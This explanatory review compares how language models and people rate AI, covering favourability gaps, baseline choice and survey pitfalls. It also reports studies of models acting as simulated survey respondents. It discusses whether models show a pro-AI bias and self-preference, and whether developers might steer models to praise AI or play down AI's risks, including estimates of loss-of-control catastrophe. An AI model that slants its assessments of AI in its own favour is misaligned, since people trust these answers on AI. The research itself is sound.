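# Do AI models rate AI too favourably? Comparisons with people, and the explanations offered

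## What is compared, and how the difference is measured

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of books, web pages and other text that the developer has gathered. In post-training, the developer trains it further on instructions, sample answers and people's ratings of its replies, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Either stage could affect how the finished model writes about artificial intelligence (AI).

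Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults and found that between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on topics such as elections, health and legal matters. Because people trust these answers, it matters whether the models rate AI more highly than people do, or more highly than the facts warrant. Showing that they do takes care, because researchers give the models different tasks, and a favourable answer means something different in each.

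### Opinions, predictions and advice

For an own-opinion question, such as whether AI will do more good than harm, the model answers as itself rather than in an assigned human role. There is no answer key, so a rating above the human average shows only that the model's output is more favourable than the answers of one particular group of people, who may be wrong. It does not show that the model holds a view. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models a single question about AI and cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs".

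A researcher can also test how well a model predicts what people would say. The researcher tells the model to answer a survey as a described person, say a 45-year-old teacher in Portugal, and compares its replies with those of real teachers. The survey result is the right answer, so a reply that is too favourable is a mistake about people. This mistake may not reflect the model's own ratings, since a model could rate AI unfavourably and still overestimate how much teachers like it.

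Users often ask models for facts or advice, such as what a job pays, how many students enrol in a course, or which subject to study. Factual answers can be compared with records, such as official pay statistics, rather than with human opinion. If jobs in AI do pay more than similar jobs elsewhere, a model that gives a higher figure for them has shown no bias. A model has a pro-AI bias only if it rates AI above comparable alternatives by more than the evidence supports. Advice is harder to score because there is no record of which degree an undecided student should choose, so researchers have to check whether the model recommends AI more often than options of similar merit.

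Some questions fall between fact and opinion. Kauk asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The answer looks like a factual estimate, but there is no record to check it against, only other people's guesses, so for measurement it counts as an opinion.

A favourable answer to any of these questions is also far from enough to show self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own text, name, maker or kind more than quality justifies.

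### The favourability gap

For own-opinion questions the basic measure is a subtraction. For one item on one scale,

favourability gap = model's mean rating − human mean rating

A positive gap means that the model rates AI more favourably than the people do. In an invented example, a model's ratings of some use of AI average 3.6 on a five-point scale, where 5 is most favourable. The general public averages 3.0 and a group of AI experts 3.7. The model's gap is then +0.6 against the public and −0.1 against the experts. The gap depends on the comparison group, so it has no meaning without a named human baseline (the group of people whose ratings are compared with the model's).

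A high risk rating is unfavourable, so for risk the formula is reversed to human mean minus model mean. When a questionnaire has many items, it is safer to compute the gap for each item and then average the gaps, because people often answer only some of the items while a model can answer them all.

The mean can mislead when opinions are very unevenly spread. Kauk compared the models' extinction estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The models' mean was 10.2% and their median was 10.0%. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, but their median was only 5%, because a minority gave very high figures (the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%). The models' estimates were therefore 6 percentage points lower than the researchers' by the mean but 5 points higher by the median, so a study that reports only one of these statistics gives an incomplete result.

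### Benefit, risk and value

Survey data suggest that a single scale from hostile to enthusiastic is a poor measure of attitudes to AI, because some people see both high risks and high benefits. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. The overlap is much larger in the UK chatbot survey, which asked milder questions. There, 77% of respondents agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 46% must have agreed with both statements.

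Enock and Margetts also asked for an overall verdict, on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The mean was 56.7 and the median 60, both slightly favourable. A single score is easy to compare with a model's answer, but it doesn't distinguish people who expect enormous benefits and enormous harms from people who expect very little of either, because both groups will answer near 50.

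The most detailed evidence on how these judgements fit together comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people, recruited to resemble the German population, about what AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements, which ranged from "AI carries out medical diagnoses" to "AI destroys humanity". They rated how likely each outcome was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether they would consider it positive or negative (its overall value).

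Participants gave each rating on a six-point scale between two opposed words, such as "useless" and "useful". The researchers rescaled the points to run from −100% to +100%, with zero as the neutral centre, so the percentages are positions on the scale, not shares of people. Averaged over all the statements, participants rated likelihood at +12.7% (fairly likely), risk at +34.7% (rather risky), benefit at −5.2% (of middling use) and value at −19.7% (on balance unwelcome).

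Ratings of individual statements show why none of these scores can stand in for another. Participants rated "AI is humorous" as slightly useless (−6.9%) but safe (−22.5% on risk), and gave it a mildly positive overall value (+9.6%). They rated "AI learns faster than humans" as useful (+21.6%) but risky (+34.6%), with a slightly negative value (−3.6%). Likelihood and value can differ even more. Participants rated misuse of AI by criminals as the second most likely of the 71 statements (+67.7%), but gave it the lowest value (−66.1%). Brauner and colleagues found no significant correlation between likelihood and value across the statements, so a model's prediction that AI will achieve great things does not by itself show that the model rates AI favourably.

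The overall value rating adds information even when risk and benefit are known, because groups weigh the two differently, as the comparison with experts shows. In the German data, the risk and benefit ratings together account for 96.5% of the variation in value between statements, with benefit weighing somewhat more than risk. But those weights describe the people who answered, so a model could match the public exactly on risk and benefit and still give a different overall value.

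Benefit ratings alone don't show whether a model favours AI, because a model that overstates AI's benefits may also overstate its risks. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026), most of the models that played the part of teachers overstated both.

Only 16 of the 71 statements in the German survey had a positive mean value, but a list that includes warfare, surveillance and crime is bound to pull the average down, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. The average of −19.7% therefore applies to this list of statements and cannot serve as Germany's opinion of AI. This does little harm to a comparison with models, provided that the model rates the same statements on the same scale. But the German −19.7% and the British 56.7 cannot show that one country is hostile to AI and the other friendly, because the surveys differ in country, year, scale and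 object (AI in general, chatbots in particular).

### Whose opinion counts as the baseline

The same group in Aachen gave the questionnaire to 119 academic AI experts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found significant differences on all four ratings:

| Mean rating, −100% to +100% | Public (1,100) | Experts (119) | Experts minus public |
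|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 | +12.5 |
| Personal risk | 34.7 | 19.3 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 | +20.5 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 | +15.7 |

Neighbouring points on the six-point scale are 40 percentage points apart after rescaling, so the experts are on average about half a step more favourable than the public on benefit and rather less than half a step on value. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall judgements and about twice as much in the public's. The experts' mean value rating is less negative than the public's but still slightly below zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.9% to +7.0%.

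A language model that reproduced the expert averages exactly would have a favourability gap of +15.7 points on value when compared with the German public, and of zero when compared with the experts. A researcher who had only the public's data might look for a particular bias in favour of AI, although the model had only given the same answers as the experts.

Experts are not necessarily the better comparison group. Brauner and colleagues recruited their experts by writing to about 450 people, found through academic contacts and public e-mail lists, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. More than half of the 119 in the sample described their own knowledge as basic or well-informed rather than expert. Experts know more about what the systems can do, but many also build AI for a living, which may contribute to their optimism. They seem the more sensible comparison for forecasts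 of what AI will be able to do, while the public is more suitable for testing whether a chatbot's tone differs from that of the people who use it.

Public opinion of AI also varies between countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the 71 statements to convenience samples of 52 people from Germany and 60 from China, and the Chinese participants were more optimistic about the benefits to society. These samples are too small to be strong evidence alone, but GovAI's overview of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, also describes people in China and India as often more positive than people in the United States and Great Britain. Within the United States, the gap between specialists and everyone else looks wide too. The summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at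 Pew, describes it as "night and day".

Use of the technology matters at least as much. In the UK survey, people who used chatbots at least weekly scored almost 19 points higher on the harm-benefit slider than those who did not, with age, gender, education and political orientation held constant. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot, against 58% in a 2026 study by Ipsos for the BBC. The true national mean is therefore probably below the published 56.7. If a model scored 65 on the same slider, the gap between it and the British public would then be larger than the one calculated from the published mean.

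### Three sources of false gaps

Even if the task is clear, the scales match and the baseline is sensible, the subtraction can still produce a gap that has nothing to do with how the model rates AI.

Public opinion about AI changes, and survey data may be years old by the time they are published. The peer-reviewed version of the expert comparison, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in April 2026, but *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates the survey to early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had set off a surge of news coverage. Training text that runs to 2025 covers two more years of products, scandals and argument. If a model trained on it gives different ratings from those Germans gave in 2023, part of the difference may be due to the passage of time, and Germans' own views might have shifted in the same direction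 since then.

An old survey can also hide a real gap, because its results may have been published online and entered the training text, where the model can pick them up and repeat them. Kauk's human data likewise come from 2023, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Agreement with a published poll is therefore weak evidence that a model shares the respondents' outlook. A new survey would solve both problems if its fieldwork were close to the date of the model's training text and the model could not have seen the results.

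**"Don't know" answers.** Many questionnaires let people decline to answer, while models are prompted to give a number. In another invented case, 100 people are asked for a rating on a five-point scale. Sixty give ratings that average 3.5, and the forty who choose "don't know" are left out of the calculation. If those forty had been required to give a rating, they might have averaged 2.5, which would lower the mean for all 100 to 3.1. A model that gives 3.5 has a gap of zero against the first mean and +0.4 against the second. If the forty had leaned towards AI instead, leaving them out would overstate how favourable the model is compared with people.

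Scales without a midpoint cause a related problem. On the German six-point scale, the two central positions are −20% and +20%. People with no strong feelings will scatter over both and average out near zero. A model that picks the same central position every time will average +20% or −20%, so a very slight preference looks like a substantial gap. It is better to give people and models the same option not to take a side, and to report separately how often each uses it.

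A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so researchers rightly ask it many times. But counting a thousand runs of one model as a thousand respondents is a mistake that makes the margin of error look tiny. The runs measure how that model answers that prompt and provide almost no evidence of how other models would answer it.

Repeated runs of one model add little information about the average across models. Kauk ran every query five times and calculated a reliability of 0.54 for a single run, meaning that roughly half of the variation in the answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest from chance differences between runs. By the standard formula for clustered samples, *r* runs of one model give as much information about that average as *r* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × 0.54) independent answers. Five runs are therefore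 equivalent to about 1.6 independent answers, and a thousand runs to about 1.9.

The right procedure is to average each model's runs first, as Kauk did (the reliability of a five-run mean was 0.85), and then to treat the models as the units. Even that may overstate the amount of independent evidence, because the 241 models came from only 33 developers. Estimates from models released since March 2026 also varied much less than those from older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points against 5.5. Kauk offers shared training data as one possible explanation. If that is correct, much of the agreement among new models comes from their having learned from the same text.

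## Models asked for their own opinion of AI

The cleanest comparison would give many models a questionnaire that people have already answered, without asking the models to play a human role. The 71 German statements that Brauner and colleagues drew up from expert workshops and earlier research would suit this well, and a model, unlike the participants, could rate all of them. No published study appears to have done this, so nobody yet knows how much models and people differ in favourability on risk, benefit and value separately. The nearest substitute is a smaller survey on how AI will affect a list of social goals.

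### AI and the development goals

In *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) asked five models how AI would affect each of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty, clean energy, good education and reduced inequality, over the next ten years. Answers ranged from 1 ("very negative impact") to 6 ("very positive impact"), with a neutral midpoint of 3.5. They ran the questionnaire 100 times on each model and gave the same questions to 105 people recruited through social media. The people's average rating was 4.57.

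| Model | Mean rating of AI's impact (1–6) | Gap against people | Share of a budget given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 5.01 | +0.44 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 4.77 | +0.20 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.70 | +0.13 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.66 | +0.09 | 46% |
| Mistral Large | 4.16 | −0.41 | 40% |

Four of the five models were more favourable than the people, but the average gap is only +0.09, less than a tenth of a scale point. With 105 participants, chance in sampling could shift the human mean by up to about a third of a point either way. That covers the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, and leaves one model that was clearly more favourable than these people and one that was clearly less so. (Bush and colleagues also print a second figure for the human average, 4.46, which would raise every gap by 0.11 without changing any sign.)

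The differences on single goals were larger than the averages suggest. On industry, innovation and infrastructure, the people gave 5.06, their highest rating for any goal, while GPT-4o gave 5.77 and LLaMA gave the maximum of 6 in every run. Both people and models rated AI lowest on reducing inequality, but the people's mean of 3.92 meant that AI would help slightly, while the models' mean of 2.83 meant that it would do some harm. The models were therefore more favourable than the people on engineering and less favourable on social justice, rather than uniformly more favourable.

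One sentence in the prompt may have raised the ratings. Early versions of the prompt had produced refusals and disclaimers such as "I cannot answer this", so Bush and colleagues added a list of prohibitions ending with "Do not include any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt". A model could also have read that sentence as an instruction to be positive about AI. It did not rule out low scores, since the models still gave low ratings for inequality. Its effect on the other ratings is unknown because all the published ratings come from the final prompt.

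The models disagreed more on a second questionnaire in the same study. Eight statements described AI and sustainability as compatible (they "can be mutually reinforcing", for instance) and five described them as in conflict. LLaMA averaged 5.52 out of 6 on the first set and 2.70 on the second. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and 3.60, so its answers leaned towards conflict, even though it had rated AI's effect on clean energy at 5.88. Five models from five developers are too few to generalise about language models, and their scores vary so much that the choice of model matters more than the average.

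Bush and colleagues also told each model to act as a decision-maker and divide a budget of one million between a green supply chain and AI for advertising. Every model gave AI less than half. LLaMA gave AI the highest ratings but the smallest budget, so for attitudes to AI, the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the questionnaire patterns carry over into practical decisions. The two answers need not conflict, since a model may rate AI as good for the environment and still allocate more to a green supply chain than to better advertising, but they do show that a favourable rating is a poor guide to what a model will recommend.

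The models differed from the human respondents more consistently on which institutions to trust with AI. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies to develop and use AI in the best interests of sustainable development. The human respondents had the least confidence in those two groups and the most in universities and international research organisations. LLaMA and Mistral, which were also built by technology companies, gave answers closer to those of the human respondents.

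### An earlier survey on artificial general intelligence

An older study, *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025), found a much larger gap. Its survey has 39 questions, answered on a five-point scale, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people do. Some questions concern feelings, such as excitement, comfort and trust. Others cover AGI's effects on healthcare, education, climate change, jobs, privacy, wealth equality and social isolation, whether people could keep it under control, and whether the respondent would use products based on it.

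Bojić and colleagues put the questions to seven models from 2023. GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.12, followed by the far smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct at 4.11. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 3.96, GPT-3.5-Turbo 3.78, PPLX-70B-Chat 3.55, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct 3.52 and Google's Bard 3.32. The models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97, a favourability gap of +0.80. Bojić and colleagues also express the scores as percentages of five. The human result of 59.4% is very slightly unfavourable, because a neutral score of 3 converts to 60%.

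The human average comes from three online samples:

- 134 people from a Serbian university network, 57.5% of them men and 44% aged 18 to 24, who averaged 3.07
- 132 people from a second such network, most of them women and again mostly young, who averaged 2.75
- 71 people from an international community of futurists, older and often with doctorates, though Serbia was still the most common country, who averaged 3.09

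Every model scored above every human sample, and a gap of 0.80 is too large to be explained by chance in sampling 337 people. But none of the samples represents a country, let alone people in general. The two university samples differ from each other by 0.32, nearly as much as Bard differs from the human average. The models also answered in English, while Bojić and colleagues translated the survey into Serbian for the human participants.

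Bojić and colleagues repeated the test on three consecutive days at the end of December 2023 to see whether the scores were stable. Out of a maximum of 195 points for the 39 questions, the totals for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2 changed by only 2 points, GPT-4's by 10, Bard's by 12 and PPLX's by 16. That averages 0.05 of a scale point per question for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2, 0.26 for GPT-4, 0.31 for Bard and 0.41 for PPLX. GPT-4's gap of +1.15 is far larger than its change between days, but Bard's gap of +0.35 is hardly larger than its own change, so three sessions are too few to say how favourable Bard was. Rankings of the models should be read with the same caution. PPLX, a further-trained version of LLaMA-2-70B, scored 0.41 below LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, but its own score changed by as much between days.

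Repeating the same wording for three days also cannot show whether a model tends to pick an answer because of its place in the list. A model that leans towards the high end of a scale would give the same flattering score every day. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers to political surveys can become statistically random once researchers correct for this tendency. Reversing the order of the options in half of the runs would expose it, and surveys of attitudes to AI need this check as much as political surveys do.

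The gap between the models' and people's ratings was large in the AGI survey and negligible in the survey on development goals, almost entirely because the people's ratings differed. If the lowest possible answer counts as 0% and the highest as 100%, the models averaged 69% in the AGI survey and 73% in the development goals survey, while the people averaged 49% and 71%. The people in the AGI survey were Serbian students, who were neutral about a hypothetical superior machine. Those in the other survey were social media users, who were favourable about AI's contribution to worthy goals. Because the questions also differed, the two studies cannot establish whether models became more or less biased towards AI between 2023 and 2025.

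The AGI survey is therefore evidence that seven early chatbots gave more favourable ratings than three particular groups of people in the winter of 2023–24, but it isn't evidence about current models. No one seems to have put the 39 questions to newer models, although Bojić and colleagues propose a standing benchmark that would repeat such tests across models, languages and dates. The survey's single average also combines hopes and fears, so it doesn't show whether the models saw more benefit than the people did or only less danger.

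Bojić and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest, since some of the companies that build language models also aim to build AGI and might steer their models towards praising it. They also mention another possible explanation, that the training text contains a lot of optimistic writing about technology. GPT-4's first place is consistent with either explanation, so the scores are not enough to tell them apart.

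### A 10% risk of catastrophe

If companies steered their models towards praising AI, we would expect the models to play down its dangers. Kauk ran the largest test of this, on models current in November 2026. He asked each one, in the exact words of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, how probable it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The model had to give a best estimate, a range that it was 90% confident contained the true probability, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk gave the models no role, background instructions or web access.

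The models' estimates varied much less than the AI researchers'. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, against 23.0 for the researchers. This difference in spread makes it hard to say whether the models rate the risk higher or lower than people do. Their median estimate of 10% is twice the researchers', so they rate the risk higher than most of these experts, but far lower than the minority who gave very high figures.

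Comparing the models with other groups of people would give a different result. Kauk notes that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and specialists in the relevant fields differ by roughly a factor of ten on this kind of question, and that the general public's estimates also vary widely. A figure of 10% therefore cannot be close to all of these estimates. Kauk worries that the models may convey an agreement about AI risk that doesn't exist among humans.

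More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to 13.2% for those at $16. Price is only a rough stand-in for capability, but if the most capable models had the strongest tendency to flatter AI, estimates should fall as price rises. Release date made no measurable difference. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, so that where an American model would say 10%, a comparable Chinese model would say about 12%.

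Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can set how much they do so. Kauk found that more reasoning barely changed the models' best estimate. A gloomier estimate after more reasoning would have hinted that the models' optimism was superficial. At the maximum setting, however, the upper end of the 90% range was 2.7 percentage points higher than at medium effort, so longer reasoning led to more allowance for very bad outcomes.

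The answers about causes also count against a bias towards protecting AI's reputation. Kauk offered four options, shuffled for every call: malicious use by people, competition between companies or states, failures within organisations, and loss of control over the AI itself. The models chose loss of control in 88% of answers, competition in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use almost never. A protective bias should have led them to blame people who misuse AI. The result doesn't show where the answers come from, however, because a model that only repeated the published debate about AI and extinction, where loss of control is a central theme, would choose the same option.

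### What the role in the prompt changes

All these comparisons assume that the model and the people answered the same question. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how easily that assumption fails. It compared 75 models with 376 people on how important six qualities are to a well-functioning AI: performance, adaptive capacity, social good, ethics and responsibility, relational integration, and agency. Most models ranked the qualities in the same order as the people did, and both gave agency a low priority, but some models exaggerated the differences in importance between the qualities.

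In Lau and colleagues' comparison, the models answered "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user", so the two groups differed both in kind and in the position from which they judged. Someone who uses an AI to get work done has an obvious reason to care about performance. An answer written from the AI's position may instead focus on the duties that developers assign to such systems. If a model gave ethics more weight than people did, the difference could come from the model itself or from the role it was given, and the comparison could not separate the two. Lau and colleagues themselves caution readers about the role framing.

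A simple remedy is to give the models both wordings. Any change in a model's answers must then come from the role, apart from chance variation between runs, which researchers can measure by repeating the questions. Comparing models and people when both answer as users gives a fairer estimate of the difference between them. A third version with no role would also be useful, because ordinary users seldom begin a question by telling the chatbot what it is.

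The list of qualities is also somewhat circular, because Lau and colleagues derived it from 11 models' answers to open questions about how AI should function. The human participants were therefore judging ideas that models had supplied, and the list would have missed any quality that matters to people but seldom appears in model outputs. However well the roles match, the result does not show whether models rate AI more favourably than people do, because ranking the qualities an AI ought to have only describes a good AI. Someone who considers existing AI dreadful could give the same ranking as an enthusiast.

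The role problem takes a different form in other questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) contains two sets of instructions for the same psychological tests. One tells the model to answer as a typical human would. The other tells it to look for something in its own operation that corresponds to the subject of the question, and to report on that instead of "what an AI 'should' say". A model told only to "rate this statement" has to choose between these two ways of answering.

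In surveys of attitudes to AI, the ambiguity is most serious when an item refers to the respondent's own life. The German survey asked how risky each development would be for the participant personally, and the AGI survey asked about willingness to use the products. A model has no job or medical records, so if it rated personal risk lower than the public did, it might only be answering the question literally. Researchers who give models such items should ask both groups about risks to people in general, even though this means collecting new human data.

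Researchers could compare a model's answers with its behaviour, for example by checking whether models that rate AI highly also write more favourable essays about it. Having another language model score thousands of essays would be faster than reading them, but the scores could be misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when models judged samples of another model's behaviour, their ratings tended to agree with that model's own questionnaire answers, whereas human ratings of the same samples did not. The models' ratings of wordiness also followed the raw length of a reply more closely, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. An automated scorer could therefore appear to confirm a pro-AI attitude that human readers would not find in the text.

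### How praise and alarm fit together

Judging by these studies, a model may well say that AI will greatly benefit clean energy and also that it has a 10% chance of ending human control of the world. Both can be true. The survey on development goals asked whether AI's effect on particular areas would be positive or negative within ten years, while the extinction question asked about one extreme event with no deadline. A 10% risk leaves a 90% chance that the event never happens, and even if it does happen, most of the benefits could come first.

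Many people also hold both attitudes, as Enock and Margetts found in the British chatbot survey. A model that has learned from what people write would have to be very one-sided to express only one of the two.

The two answers do conflict when the question is whether AI is good on the whole. Suppose AI brings a benefit of size *B* with probability 0.9 and a catastrophic loss of size *L* with probability 0.1. The expected result is 0.9*B* − 0.1*L*, which is positive only if *L* is less than nine times *B*. Most people would presumably consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as cheaper energy and better medicine are good. Someone who believes the 10% figure and still says AI will do more good than harm must expect enormous benefits, give little weight to extinction, or have left it out of the calculation.

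The likeliest explanation for models seems to be that they leave extinction out, because a question about schools or hospitals gives no reason to bring it up. GPT-4o's answers to Bush and colleagues show how much framing can matter within a single model. It was enthusiastic about clean energy when asked about AI's effect on that goal, but doubtful when the statements concerned AI and sustainability in general. It may have been weighing the electricity that AI consumes or merely reacting to different wording, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

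So far, praise and alarm about AI have been found in separate studies, with different prompts and mostly different models. The German questionnaire by Brauner and colleagues could test how the two are related, because it includes both everyday uses and the destruction of humanity. If a model rated every item, researchers could see whether the expectation of disaster lowers its opinion of the everyday uses.

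## Models answering surveys about AI in the place of people

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers, companies and policy analysts now ask a language model how people would answer. Two large tests from 2026 compared such answers about AI with those of real people. Models playing teachers gave answers more favourable to AI than real teachers did. Models playing European workers mostly matched the workers' general attitudes roughly, but overstated their hostility to employers' use of AI.

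### How a simulated respondent is made

The researcher first writes a profile of the person the model will play, which can be very short. In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues told the model only that it was a primary or secondary school teacher, and in some runs they named a country. Other researchers write a separate profile for every real person who took the survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes such "digital twins", which let researchers compare each simulated answer with the real person's. Pew could also give each twin that person's survey weight, which corrects for over- or under-represented groups.

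In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) wrote unusually detailed profiles of people who had answered a Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion surveys. Each profile gave the person's country, age, gender, education, household, occupation, sector and size of workplace. It also covered money troubles, life satisfaction, internet use, interest in politics, trust in institutions, and how far AI already helped to manage the person's work, for instance by setting schedules or assessing performance. The researchers left out every answer that the model had to predict, so that it could not copy them.

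The prompt gives the profile first, then the survey questions, the permitted answers and an instruction to reply with one number per question in a computer-readable format. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues sent all the questions in a single request, so that one simulated person answered the whole questionnaire, as a real person would.

The researcher then combines the numbers exactly as for the human answers. Suppose that eight questions have a scale from 1 to 4 and that a simulated worker's answers add up to 18, an average of 2.25. If the real worker's answers average 2.5, the error for this person is −0.25. For the whole sample,

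bias = average of (simulated score − real score)

As with the favourability gap, a positive figure means too favourable a picture of AI, but here zero is the correct result.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. If a model put Japanese teachers 0.4 points too high and Vietnamese teachers 0.4 points too low, its bias would be zero even though it was wrong about both. The average absolute difference, which ignores the sign, would be 0.4. Tao and colleagues report absolute differences and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report signed bias, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

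### Teachers in 55 countries

The human answers in the teacher study come from TALIS, an international survey of teachers by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In its 2024 round, 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories rated ten statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Five statements described benefits, such as help with lesson plans, adapting material to pupils' abilities and administrative tasks. The other five described risks, including cheating, incorrect recommendations and threats to the privacy of student data.

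Tao and colleagues gave the same statements to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast, testing each at a high reasoning setting and with little or no reasoning. All of them overstated the benefits that teachers see. Their benefit scores came close to or exceeded the average for the most enthusiastic country.

Most of them also overstated the risks. Grok without reasoning matched the teachers' average and Gemini without reasoning came close, but GPT-5.2 gave a higher risk score than the teachers of any country. The typical simulated teacher therefore rated both benefits and risks very high, which teachers in no surveyed country did. Teachers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan saw strong benefits and low risks, while those in France and most Nordic countries saw fewer benefits and more risks. Teachers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States rated both fairly high, so the simulated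 teacher looks like an exaggerated version of an English-speaking one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may have been affected by prompting the models only in English, since the real teachers answered in their local survey languages.

When the prompt named no country, Claude with high reasoning missed the countries' benefit averages by 0.328 points on average, and Gemini without reasoning missed them by 0.822. These errors are 11% and 27% of the three-point range of the 1-to-4 scale. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a single answer cannot match 55 countries with different averages.

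Naming the country should have removed this part of the error, but it made little difference. Gemini's benefit error fell from 0.822 to 0.696 without reasoning and from 0.562 to 0.504 with it. Grok's fell from 0.402 to 0.393 without reasoning, a statistically significant change but a trivial one. Claude's error with high reasoning rose from 0.328 to 0.379. These are the average absolute differences for all the models once the prompt named a country:

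| Model | Benefits, high reasoning | Benefits, low or none | Risks, high reasoning | Risks, low or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.398 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.465 | 0.393 | 0.301 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.504 | 0.696 | 0.287 | 0.111 |

More reasoning did not help consistently either. It made almost no difference to Claude and GPT-5.2, and it made Grok less accurate about both benefits and risks. Gemini became more accurate about benefits but less accurate about risks.

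For every model except GPT-5.2, the benefit errors are clearly larger than the risk errors. Most of these errors were overstatements, so these models may favour AI on balance. The evidence is only suggestive because absolute differences don't show whether an error was an overstatement or an understatement, and none of the ten statements was about whether AI is good for education overall.

Gemini's results also show that a model can put countries in roughly the right order while getting the level of their scores wrong. Its simulated benefit scores had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the real ones (1 would mean an identical order), but its benefit errors were the largest of all. Claude's correlations were close to zero, so its scores gave almost no information about how one country's teachers compare with another's. A ministry might do quite well using Gemini to guess whether Danish teachers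 are warier than Singaporean ones, but it would be badly misled about how enthusiastic either group is.

### European workers

The Eurobarometer study covers a wider range of questions about AI. The survey took place in all 27 EU countries in April and May 2024, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues kept respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired. They combined 18 questions into three indices, each running from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favourable to AI:

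- **General attitudes** (5 questions, 10,935 people) covers the impact of AI and other recent digital technologies on the economy, society and quality of life, among other things.
- **Effects at work** (5 questions, 12,583 people) asks, for example, whether AI is necessary for boring jobs and whether it can make accurate decisions.
- **Workplace uses** (8 questions, the same 12,583 people) asks how positively people see AI that selects job applicants, allocates tasks, handles personal data, improves safety, monitors workers, assesses their performance or dismisses them automatically.

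The table gives the bias of each model. The approximate human means follow from subtracting the bias from the models' published averages.

| Index (1–4) | People's mean | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attitudes | 2.89 | +0.070 | −0.020 | −0.009 | −0.179 |
| Effects at work | 2.82 | −0.065 | +0.068 | +0.146 | −0.424 |
| Workplace uses | 2.38 | −0.255 | −0.272 | −0.331 | −0.686 |

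On general attitudes, three of the four models came within 0.07 points of the real average. On effects at work, two models were slightly too favourable and two were not favourable enough. On workplace uses, all four models gave answers less favourable to AI than people's real answers. Grok's bias was −0.686, or 23% of the three-point range, and the smallest bias, Claude's, was −0.255, or 8.5%. With more than 10,000 people on each index, sampling error could shift these figures by only a few hundredths of a point.

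On average, people rate AI as a tool of workplace management about 0.51 points lower than AI in general, and a little below the neutral midpoint of 2.5. The models also rate it lower, but they exaggerate the difference. The drop is 0.76 points for GPT, about 0.83 for Claude and Gemini, and 1.02 for Grok, which is twice the drop among people.

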